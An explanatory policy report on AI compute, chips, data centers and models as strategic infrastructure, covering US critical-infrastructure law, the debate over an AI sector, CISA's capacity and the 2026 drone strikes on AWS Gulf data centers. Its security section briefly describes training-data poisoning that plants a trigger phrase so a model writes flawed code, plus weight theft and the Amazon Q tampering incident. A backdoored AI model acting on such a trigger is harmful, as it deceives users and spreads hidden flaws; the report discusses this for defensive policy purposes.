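# AI Compute, Models and Supply Chains as Strategic Infrastructure: Security Standards and Supply-Chain Resilience

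## What AI runs on and what makes infrastructure critical

Artificial intelligence (AI) infrastructure consists of the chips, buildings, power supplies, networks and software that developers need to build AI models and deliver them to users. Private companies own most of it. Hospitals, banks, armies and government offices now rely on these models, and a growing number of officials and researchers argue that the state should protect this infrastructure as it protects power grids and telephone networks. In the United States, the debate centers on whether AI belongs in the legal category of critical infrastructure. Johnson (2026) reported on one proposal to add it in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Others use "strategic infrastructure", a policy term with no fixed legal meaning, for assets that a state wants to protect, expand and keep from rivals because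 its power depends on them.

### From a chip design to a chatbot

Building and running an AI model both consist mainly of enormous numbers of multiplications. The chips that do this work are called accelerators, and the best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Nvidia is the leading designer, while Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design their own, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Most of these companies hire other firms to manufacture their chips.

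Processors are made in a fabrication plant, or fab, which prints circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The printing machines come mainly from ASML of the Netherlands, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC of Taiwan controls about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication. AI processors need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so they use high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the three companies that make this memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. They stack several memory dies so that the stack can sit right next to the processor.

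Packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's method, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin piece of silicon called an interposer. Packaging used to be a cheap last step. Now it determines a chip's bandwidth, its power use and how many working units come out of a batch of expensive dies, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the processor dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, so if a fab stopped today, there would be a gap in deliveries about four months later. The suppliers of the boards and racks that hold the finished accelerators are scattered across Asia, the United States and countries such as Mexico, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes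 this part of the chain as hard to trace.

The racks go into a data center, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and network links. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the largest, and AI developers either rent space there or build their own. Utilities bring the power over high-voltage lines, sometimes supplemented by on-site generators, and telecommunications companies lay the fiber-optic cable. One Meta site in Louisiana needs two gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. That figure appears in *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, with OpenAI among its funders. The study found that the American power sector had essentially no spare capacity for new data centers.

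Inside an AI data center, thousands of accelerators work together on a training run. The model starts as arbitrary numbers. The cluster feeds it text, images and other data, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers to reduce them, repeating this for weeks or months. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Even a trillion weights fit on a portable drive, since at two bytes each they take up two terabytes. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produce the most capable models.

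Most users reach a model through an app or through their own software, which calls it over the internet. A server that holds a copy of the weights computes the reply. Developers sell this access directly and through cloud companies. The service also depends on login systems, filters and billing software, and if any of them fails, users lose access just as they would if the chips failed.

Researchers draw the boundaries of this chain differently. CSIS counts models, data centers, chips and energy. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) puts power generation and grid connections in a single infrastructure layer and treats data as a separate layer. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), excludes the energy sector but counts power generation built for a particular data center as part of AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain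 concentration, traces the inputs back to refined minerals. These differences matter when lawmakers write rules, because a rule for "AI infrastructure" could bind a handful of model developers or extend to a metal refinery.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify harm to a computer system by which of three goals it undermines. Confidentiality means only authorized people can read information. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the data or software. Availability means the system works when its users need it.

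The theft of model weights is the standard AI example of lost confidentiality. An intruder copies the weights from a developer's servers, and the developer may not notice because the service keeps running as before. The thief can then run the model without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can revoke the copy.

Poisoning a training run breaks the model's integrity. The attacker plants documents in the training data so that the finished model behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears, and then, for example, writes code with a hidden flaw. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this worse than an attack that knocks a system offline, because the system seems to perform well while malicious code spreads through whatever depends on it.

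Users notice a data center outage at once. If a fire or a failed cooling system shuts down the building, any bank or clinic whose software calls a model there has to wait or switch to an alternative. The owner loses no secrets, and repairs will restore the service.

These goals can conflict. A developer that stores its model weights at six sites can keep operating if it loses one, but a thief then has six places to steal them from.

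### What American law counts as critical

U.S. law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual," so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of these. Congress wrote this definition in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks (*Critical infrastructures protection*, 42 U.S.C. 5195c).

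The word "virtual" lets a cloud service or a model qualify as readily as a dam. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "debilitating", so officials have to judge. The test concerns the loss of a system, so it fits an outage well, and it fits a poisoned model tolerably if one accepts that a system nobody can trust is incapacitated. It fits theft badly because copying a file doesn't destroy or stop anything. Anyone who wants weights protected under this definition therefore has to argue from what the thief might do next. The policy aim in the same section also concerns disruptions, which should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable."

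Presidential directives divide the field into 16 sectors. Designation is the official act of placing a sector or an asset on the government's list, and every sector has at least one sector risk management agency, the federal body that leads work with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives this allocation:

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
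| Homeland Security with another agency | Government facilities (General Services Administration); transportation systems (Department of Transportation) |
| Department of Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Department of the Treasury | Financial services |
| Department of Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
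| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

AI is not one of the sixteen designated U.S. critical infrastructure sectors. In June 2026, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposed AI data centers as the seventeenth, and CISA, the agency that coordinates the sectors, has a four-part test for such candidates. The existing sectors already cover much of the AI stack, however. The information technology sector includes hardware manufacturers, software developers and service providers, while power lines belong to the energy sector and fiber to communications. The 2026 national cyber strategy, in SecurityWeek's summary, lists data centers alongside the energy grid, water utilities and hospitals. The open question is therefore whether AI needs a sector of its own.

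Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018 within the Department of Homeland Security. CISA is the national coordinator for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and it leads or helps lead ten of them on the department's behalf. Infrastructure owners can ask it for free vulnerability scans, security assessments and threat information. Its powers to compel action are narrow. It can order federal agencies to fix their own systems, and it can subpoena internet providers to identify the owner of an exposed machine. In 2022 Congress told it to write a rule requiring many operators to report serious cyber incidents. In February 2026 the department was still arranging meetings to hear comments on the draft.

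The sector agencies have a similar job on a smaller scale. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes them as departments that supply expertise on a sector and lead or support its security programs. Private owners take part voluntarily. Agency officials told GAO that voluntary participation and little or no funding for the work made it hard to know what was happening in their sectors. The Congressional Research Service adds that only the Environmental Protection Agency had procedures for checking whether its efforts worked.

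Designation as critical infrastructure brings a sector into a federal protection system that has since weakened. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework under which companies and officials could discuss vulnerabilities in confidence, and its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board ended at the same time. CISA also lost many of its staff that year. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an agency rebuilding after staffing cuts, with a yearlong schedule for reviewing what it can do.

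### Protecting assets, protecting functions

After 2001, the government began by listing critical assets. Homeland Security's database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks among them. Entries were also inconsistent, with San Francisco listing its light rail system as one asset while New York listed subway stations individually. Later reforms cut the priority list to 1,404 assets by May 2021, but the Congressional Research Service recounts that CISA and others still told auditors the results were of little use.

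A facility's importance depends on circumstances. On the coldest day of the year in January 2019, a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan led the governor to urge residents to turn down their thermostats and automakers to halt production. The same fire on a mild day in May would have drawn little attention.

The alternative is to start from the functions society needs. CISA's *National Critical Functions*, first published in 2019, lists 55, such as distributing electricity and routing internet traffic, whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating. Including corruption is useful because it covers loss of integrity, which the statute covers only under a broad reading. Planners who take this approach try to reduce dependence on any single component through spare capacity, agreed standards and rehearsed fallbacks. Federal policy mixes the two approaches.

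Protecting AI assets and protecting the functions that depend on them lead to different spending. Someone protecting assets puts guards and better locks on the largest data center. If the goal is to protect functions, a planner asks whether a hospital could still read its scans if that data center burned down, and may decide to spend the money on a second provider or on a procedure that works without AI.

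### Critical, strategic, essential, controlled

People in this debate use "critical" and "strategic" almost interchangeably. An asset is critical if losing it would do grave harm, and the natural response is to provide for backup and repair. It is strategic if it is a source of national power, which calls for having more of it and keeping it from adversaries. Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA treats computing infrastructure as strategic in this sense, ranking it with energy reserves and military production and comparing decisions about who gets the best chips to agreements on military bases. American policy treats it similarly. Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes AI data centers among the technologies essential to national security, prosperity and scientific leadership. A presidential directive of June 2026 told agencies to guard frontier models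 and their data centers from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

An essential service is one that someone has a legal duty to keep running. In the United States, designating infrastructure as critical does not create that duty by itself. Separate laws do, sector by sector. For example, the Secretary of Energy can order grid operators to take emergency measures. The distinction became less clear in 2020, when CISA published advisory guidance on which critical infrastructure workers should stay on the job during the pandemic, and some states gave it legal force by writing it into their closure rules.

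A controlled technology is one that a government bars certain buyers from acquiring, usually through export licenses. The government fears that a rival will gain the technology, and it hardly matters whether losing it would harm its owner.

Four cases show how far apart these ideas lie. The verdicts apply the definitions above to typical examples, and some are open to dispute.

| Case | Critical? | Strategic? | Essential service? | Controlled technology? |
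|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training cluster | Weakly, while it only trains | Yes | No | Its accelerators are |
| Hospital's cloud region | Yes, if the hospital has no fallback | Hardly | In part | Mostly no |
| Lithography plant | Yes, but the harm comes slowly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open-weight model | Rarely | Arguably | No | No, once published |

If a frontier training cluster burned down, its owner would lose billions of dollars and the next model would be late, but no patient would go untreated that week. The cluster therefore doesn't fit well under a definition of critical infrastructure based on debilitating loss, though "strategic" describes it very well because it produces the models that rival states want. It becomes increasingly critical once its owner stops training and uses the same accelerators to answer requests from hospitals and banks.

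A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area that a provider runs as a unit. If a region that stores a hospital's records and runs its imaging software fails, people could be hurt within hours, even if the region holds no technology a foreign power would want to steal. U.S. federal health-privacy rules require the hospital and its cloud provider to have backup and recovery plans, but not to keep services running without interruption. European law goes further and gives cloud and data-center companies general risk-management duties that include business continuity.

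The lithography plant, where ASML builds the machines that print chips, is the oddest of the four for the US government. The plant could count as vital to the United States because the statutory definition doesn't require a US location, yet CISA has no authority over a factory in the Netherlands. If the plant were lost, fabs would keep printing chips with the machines they own, but they would be short of spare parts and unable to expand, so the shortage of accelerators would build over months and years. Government policy on these machines has mostly been to restrict who may buy them, and the Dutch government requires export licenses for the advanced models.

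Most of these tools do not apply to an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The weights are not secret, American export rules generally do not restrict published software, and thousands of copies remain if any one server is lost. Integrity still needs protection, because a flaw planted in the original spreads with every copy. It ends up in products whose makers may not remember which model they started from, and the developer cannot make them replace it.

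## Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

In its defense bill for 2021, Congress asked for a method of deciding which industries deserve a critical infrastructure sector of their own. CISA responded with a four-part test. As Americans for Responsible Innovation sets it out, a candidate must meet these conditions:

1. Its assets, systems or networks belong together because they do a shared job for the economy, the government or the public.
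2. Disrupting it would have debilitating effects on national security, economic security, public health or safety.
3. Existing regulations, policies and governing bodies do not adequately manage its sector-wide risks.
4. It would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation offers.

The group's August 2026 report argues that AI meets all four and that the president should designate it a critical infrastructure sector. Current and former officials disagree with parts of that argument, including some who expect the government to eventually bring AI companies into the system.

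### One sector or parts of several

The group's proposed sector would cover any organization, facility, technology or industry whose "primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems. It would have four components: models and their software, including the weights; data centers and the hardware in them; the design and manufacture of AI chips; and the platforms that deliver models to customers. Power, water and communications would remain separate sectors, but any of their equipment that is built for AI computing or inseparable from it would fall within the AI sector.

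The "primary purpose" test is hard to apply. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is primarily an AI company. Because the definition covers facilities as well as organizations, an agency could include an Amazon building full of accelerators and leave out an Amazon warehouse. But many cloud data centers run AI alongside ordinary databases and websites, and the mix shifts as their customers change.

AI also overlaps with the information technology sector. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that the government might add frontier models to that sector or to telecommunications instead of creating a new one. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, doubts that AI itself is infrastructure. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he described AI as "generated and derived from" critical infrastructure, and the data centers and communications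 links behind it as "probably critical." On that view, the government should protect data centers and treat models as their products.

Overlap alone can't disqualify AI, though, because the existing sectors overlap too. Montgomery (2026) testified to Congress in April that data centers and cloud infrastructure already fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. The energy sector includes both oil pipelines and power plants. AI meets the first condition about as well as information technology does, if someone draws a workable boundary. The American Security Project proposed a sector limited to data centers, similar to what Britain designated in 2024. Such a sector would be easier to administer but would leave out the models, where Americans for Responsible Innovation sees the newest risks.

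### How much would a disruption hurt?

Much of the evidence for the second condition concerns how widely people use AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees used AI applications at least several times a week. In a 2025 survey, 51 percent of professional software developers used AI tools daily. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI in reviewing drug applications, and the Pentagon has made Maven, Palantir's military AI system, an official long-term program. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and energy companies use it to predict when grid equipment needs maintenance.

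Widespread use doesn't show what would happen if the systems stopped. A drug reviewer can still read an application without AI, and a programmer can still write code, though more slowly. A company that loses access to one model can often switch to a competitor's, especially if it has prepared its software for the change. The group itself cites a 2025 MIT study in its footnotes, in which 60 percent of organizations had evaluated AI tools built for businesses but only 5 percent had put one into production. That share is probably higher now. The examples also mix very different technologies. If OpenAI's data centers shut down, a bank that trained its own fraud-detection model and runs it on its own servers could keep using it.

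The serious harm caused by losing a data center is easier to show. In October 2025 a configuration error in one Amazon cloud region disrupted Venmo, Signal, Delta Air Lines and several banks. Montgomery says the outage lasted less than a day and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. The Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers in March 2026 also cut off services people used every day. But most of the services that failed were ordinary cloud computing, so these cases support protecting data centers more than making AI a critical infrastructure sector.

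The group's better argument is that a lot of software depends on a few models. A handful of companies build the foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies adapt into products, and train them on substantially overlapping data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, calls this shared reliance an "algorithmic monoculture" and warns that it can make institutions more likely to fail together. A hospital, a bank and a utility might buy products from three vendors without realizing all three run on the same model. If someone had tampered with that model, switching among these vendors wouldn't help, and the customers might not know they needed to change anything.

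In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, which shows how far a single compromise can reach. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. But the attacker altered the tool, not the model behind it, and the information technology sector already deals with this weakness in ordinary software. Given how companies build their products, it is reasonable to infer that a poisoned foundation model could do damage in several sectors at once, but this incident isn't an example of that.

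Today's substitutes for AI may also disappear. The group cites a review of 74 studies from health care, aviation and the military, which found that people supervise less well once an automated system gives them an answer. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. A utility that could return to manual operation this year might, in ten years, have no staff who remember how.

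Pendleton and colleagues focus on the organizations that use AI. They write that a model failure at a bank might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a water utility might leave the pipes dry. The harm depends on what the user has connected to the model. They compare the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They advise building in resilience now, before AI becomes too deeply embedded for companies to change course cheaply.

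This approach protects functions, as CISA uses the term in its list of national critical functions. Designating AI developers would leave this problem largely untouched, since an agency that works with OpenAI has no particular influence over whether a water company keeps staff who can run the pumps by hand. The two approaches are compatible. Bob Kolasky, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper and formerly headed CISA's National Risk Management Center, told Johnson that he expects AI companies and data center operators to be designated eventually, and that every sector needs to understand its own dependence on AI.

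### The gap, and the sectors that failed to qualify

Americans for Responsible Innovation lists four vulnerabilities that it considers unique to AI: poisoned training data, stolen model weights, distillation (training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities) and the concentration of foundation models. The group argues that existing arrangements are inadequate because no federal authority manages these risks on the scale that the use of AI requires.

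Theft and distillation are weak evidence that AI should be a critical infrastructure sector, because a copied model keeps running for its users. These risks might justify better protection of secrets without justifying a critical infrastructure designation. Poisoning and concentration are stronger evidence because they could make a service unreliable for everyone who depends on it.

The government has also acted on some of these risks without creating a new sector. In April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy told agencies to share information with companies about industrial-scale distillation campaigns. In February, CyberScoop reported that CISA was planning an information sharing and analysis center for AI, like those that companies in other industries use to exchange threat warnings. Supporters of designation can fairly respond that these efforts are separate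 and that no agency is responsible for finding risks they miss.

Two earlier candidates, space and the bioeconomy, were considered but not designated. CISA's *Section 9002(b) Report*, which contained the four-part test, saw an opportunity to designate both, subject to further review. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission, argued for designating space because adversaries had attacked and spied on space systems, other sectors depended on those systems, the technology was unusual, and much of the ground equipment was abroad. President Biden's memorandum of April 2024 nevertheless kept the same 16 sectors, as reported in Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024).

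Officials said that a separate sector for space made no sense because space was already part of so many others, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough to justify one. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks neither objection applies to AI. It argues that the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission already had authority over space systems, while nobody has comparable authority over AI, and that AI's vulnerabilities are new. This answers the bioeconomy objection fairly well but the space objection less well, because the group's own examples of AI in banks, power grids and government offices show that AI is also part of many sectors.

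Montgomery, who still wants a space sector, answers this objection by arguing that entanglement across sectors is why one agency should take charge. The Biden administration could have accepted that reasoning in 2024 but did not. Cloud computing is an even closer precedent for AI, since AI models often run in the same buildings as cloud services and belong to the same companies. Hayden told Johnson that the cloud industry had also sought designation, but it still has no sector of its own.

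Hayden's explanation concerns bureaucracy more than the four conditions. He recalled that the attempt to create a space sector was "as complicated as trying to find an owner," because every agency had to agree on which one would lead. He predicts that agencies will fight over leadership on AI too. The Commerce and Treasury departments have been prominent in AI policy under President Trump, while Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead because it already coordinates across departments.

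### The House hearing of April 29, 2026

A House Homeland Security subcommittee took up the question of data centers, along with telecommunications networks and satellites, in April 2026. Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, told the members that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 63 percent of the cloud market and that critical services relied on them. He did not ask for an AI sector or a data center sector. He made six recommendations:

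1. Congress should fund CISA fully and require an assessment of the workforce it needs.
2. The subcommittee should ask Homeland Security for an update on its replacement for the disbanded council where companies and officials had discussed vulnerabilities.
3. Members should press the White House to nominate a CISA director.
4. Congress should designate space systems as the seventeenth sector, with NASA as its lead agency but without new regulatory powers.
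5. Congress should require CISA to explain how it distinguishes the communications and information technology sectors, and where data centers and cloud infrastructure belong.
6. Congress should require new plans for every sector, and for the country as a whole, every two years.

Five of the six would repair or clarify the existing system. Montgomery had reason to start there, because the most recent public plan for the communications sector dated from 2015 and the last finalized national plan from 2013. CISA had given auditors a newer communications plan in September 2025, but Montgomery wrote that it did not appear to be available online.

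ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) quotes a commentator named Krell, who said that when a major data center fails, the damage spreads beyond the company that owns it. Krell therefore thought a designation could help if it settled who was responsible and how they would respond, but complained that Washington keeps "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it."

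### What designation would bring

Hayden told Johnson that a designated industry gains access to threat intelligence prepared for it, help with incident response and continuity of operations, cybersecurity software, and federal systems such as the network-monitoring program Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation. Much of this is free. Designation also affects which industries agencies help first when resources are short. Americans for Responsible Innovation says designation would also give AI a lead agency, intelligence estimates of the risks to it, a place in the national risk plan, and a list of the AI companies whose failure would matter most.

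| Benefit or obligation | Does designation bring it? |
|---|---|
| Lead federal agency | Yes |
| Councils where companies and officials meet | Yes, though some kinds are possible without a new sector |
| Tailored threat intelligence | Yes, if agencies have the staff to produce it |
| Help with incidents and continuity | Yes, within the limits of agency budgets |
| Duty to report serious cyber incidents | Only once CISA's reporting rule is in force |
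| Binding security standards | No, they need separate legal authority |
| More money for the lead agency | No, Congress has to appropriate it |

Designation alone does not require a data center to improve its physical security or a developer to encrypt its weights. In its proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore separately asks Congress to have CISA create a task force that would audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centers and work with companies on enforceable standards. The group also wants the lead agency to coordinate the use of the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private production. The act is one source of the fear that designation could lead to state control.

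The reporting duty comes closest to an immediate obligation, but it is also incomplete, because CISA was still finalizing the rule in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). The underlying law applies to companies in the existing sectors, so a large AI developer that counts as an information technology company may have to report even if AI does not become its own sector.

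The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University, argues that critical infrastructure policy is too vague and broad to be a basis for regulating AI. This objection applies more to a later law built on the designation than to the designation itself, which would mostly offer voluntary help. Kolasky raised a problem that affects even the voluntary help. He told Johnson that the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, so telling AI companies to work like other sectors would give them no clear model. How much a sector's members benefit depends heavily on the agency in charge and on how much effort the companies put in.

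### ANCHOR-CI, the new meeting place

In March 2025, Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which had provided a framework for confidential talks between companies and officials for almost two decades. Companies are reluctant to discuss their security weaknesses with officials if the conversation could become public or lead to penalties, and without CIPAC some industries stopped sharing information. The oil and gas sector, for example, withheld the findings of a cyber working group, according to a policy brief from FDD (2026).

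The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived in July 2026. Smart Cities Dive describes four kinds of councils: those for individual sectors, those for problems that cross sectors, industry councils for industries that span several sectors, and regional councils for operators in one area. ANCHOR-CI has a two-year term, which the department can renew.

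Industries used to choose their own representatives, but CISA now has more control. It approves the councils, their leaders and their members, as HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* explains, and its director can appoint more members. In CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, Kolasky called for consistent procedures so that membership wouldn't depend on an administration's favor.

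The new structure weakens the argument that AI needs its own sector for coordination. Hayden told Johnson that CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing sectors and convene meetings quickly when a threat appears. An industry council looks well suited to AI, whose suppliers and developers are spread across information technology, communications and manufacturing. CISA could therefore convene Anthropic, Nvidia and a data center operator without waiting for the president to designate AI a sector. These companies would still lack a dedicated lead agency and a formal claim on federal attention.

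Companies might also hold back in discussions with the government. FDD says ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections, while Smart Cities Dive reports that it omits the old liability protections. They may be referring to different protections. The new councils are exempt from the federal law that opens advisory committee meetings to the public, so a company can speak privately, but it may still worry about what regulators will do if it admits to a failure. Errol Weiss of the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center said the government had to address that risk if it wanted candid discussions.

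### Could CISA do the job?

CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The cuts were heavy in the work a new sector would need. Montgomery cites press reports that the division that works with outside partners lost as much as 95 percent of its staff. In late August 2026, CISA stopped offering six types of free security assessments to infrastructure operators, according to McKay's *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (2026). The agency called the services redundant. James Lewis, a cyber policy researcher, told McKay that CISA was already no longer functional.

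That judgment may be too harsh, because CISA has begun to hire again. In September, Geller reported that about 250 new employees were on the way. But the president's proposed budget for 2027 could eliminate up to 766 positions. Congress softened the previous year's cuts and may do so again. As of mid-November, the government was running on temporary funding that expires on December 11, so CISA had no settled budget to plan around. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's chief information security officer, as director, and the Senate scheduled his confirmation hearing for November 19.

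CISA also has problems that more staff wouldn't solve. In 2023, before the cuts, GAO found that CISA had set no milestones or timelines for completing its work to help the agencies that lead the sectors. CISA's record in the communications sector, which shares data centers and networks with AI, is also discouraging. Chinese hackers broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies in the Salt Typhoon campaign, and the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee later raised concerns about how CISA had handled its role as the sector's lead agency.

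Andersen himself said in March 2026 that agencies shouldn't adhere too strictly to lead-agency designations, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*. He wants whichever agency has the best relationship with a company to take the lead, whether that is CISA, the FBI or the Department of Energy. This could work well in an emergency if the agencies already know whom to call. But it makes sector designation less attractive to AI companies that hope for a single, clearly responsible office.

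On October 4, 2026, Trump announced another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). CISA was absent from public discussions of the task force. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' warnings that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

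The task force faces the same difficulty as ANCHOR-CI. At a meeting on November 12, it discussed how to encourage infrastructure providers to report details of AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). If the White House keeps this work for itself, CISA would lead an AI sector only in name, and companies would take their most important problems elsewhere.

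### No designation so far

As of early December 2026, neither the president nor Congress had announced a critical infrastructure sector for AI or data centers. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to create one through a national security memorandum, as Biden used in 2024. Congress could also create one by law, as Montgomery asked it to do for space.

Federal law, as published by GovInfo, requires Homeland Security to evaluate the list of critical infrastructure sectors at least once every five years. CISA's first report on the list dates from 2021, so an occasion to decide whether to add AI is close. But Andersen told an airport security conference that CISA was moving away from broad sectors and toward the particular systems that adversaries are most likely to attack, which he called the "crown jewels," GovCIO Media reported. CISA could include a large AI data center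 among those systems without creating a new sector, though it would have to choose more carefully than Homeland Security did for its earlier database of key assets.

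## Keeping compute running: sites, power and networks

When an AI data center fails, its users need some way to carry on. In June 2026 the American Security Project defined continuity of compute as ensuring that AI data centers "remain operational in the case of disruption", whether deliberate or accidental. That is a little narrow, because a service can move to another site if its data center fails. A broader definition is the ability to keep essential AI services running through an attack or failure, and how hard that is depends on what fails.

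Developers periodically save the partly trained weights in files called checkpoints. If a training site goes down, a run with a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere loses only hours or days of work. The developer still needs another cluster of similar size to continue, and may not have one.

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. A loss of inference capacity is often partial. The developer can slow replies, cap usage or turn away free users to keep paying customers online.

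Losing a cloud region takes down databases, login systems and stored files along with the accelerators. An app whose AI model is still running in Virginia will fail if its customer records were in the lost region.

### The March 2026 strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, in the first days of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates lost power. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, first reported a "localized power issue." Five hours later it said that "objects" had struck the building and started a fire, and that the fire department had shut off the power, including the generators.

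*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that each Amazon Web Services (AWS) region has at least three availability zones, physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over. In the UAE this worked at first. AWS's main storage service kept working normally, and customers using several zones were unaffected. AWS advised the other customers to move to the zones that still worked, which is good advice after a power failure.

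At about 10 the next morning, a second UAE zone lost power. Storage requests began failing at high rates, customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, and the console they use to control their systems broke down. A zone in Bahrain failed at almost the same time. About 36 hours after the first hit, Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and that a drone had also hit near one of its facilities in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. The Uptime Institute, which rates data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

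TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the loss of the two UAE zones as simultaneous, but AWS's log shows that they failed about 17 hours apart. Customers who followed the early advice might have moved into the zone that failed next. Leaving the region on the first evening would have spared them the worst of the disruption.

EnterpriseAM, a business news service whose own website went down, reported outages or poor performance at the ride-hailing app Careem, the delivery app Talabat, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the trading app Sarwa. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* reported disruptions at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and Emirates NBD through March 4. It is uncertain whether the strikes caused the banks' problems. The National's *Banks can't afford to fall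 behind on AI* (2026) described a regionwide IT breakdown on March 2 and said it was not clear whether the strikes were the cause.

AWS's log also lists disruptions in the UAE to two AI services: Bedrock, through which customers rent AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build their own. Both were still listed in mid-November.

How quickly a company recovered depended largely on what it had copied elsewhere before March 1. Database customers with copies in several regions could expect little or no impact, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). Careem and the other apps came back within days as they moved to Amazon facilities in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM also moved, but had to restore missing data by hand from its local systems. Engineers at one software company tried to switch to Bahrain's surviving zones but were blocked because critical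 AWS services there did not respond, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again later in March, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). By March 26, MongoDB customers could no longer modify their databases there. Iran struck again on April 1, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at the site, as News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reported. With a second zone down, the whole region became unavailable. AWS says most customers had already left the region.

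Amazon's estimates of the recovery time kept growing. On March 1 the company expected power to return within hours, and on March 2 it expected repairs to take at least a day. On April 30 it said recovery would take several months. On September 15 it announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone to fail. By then, most UAE customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

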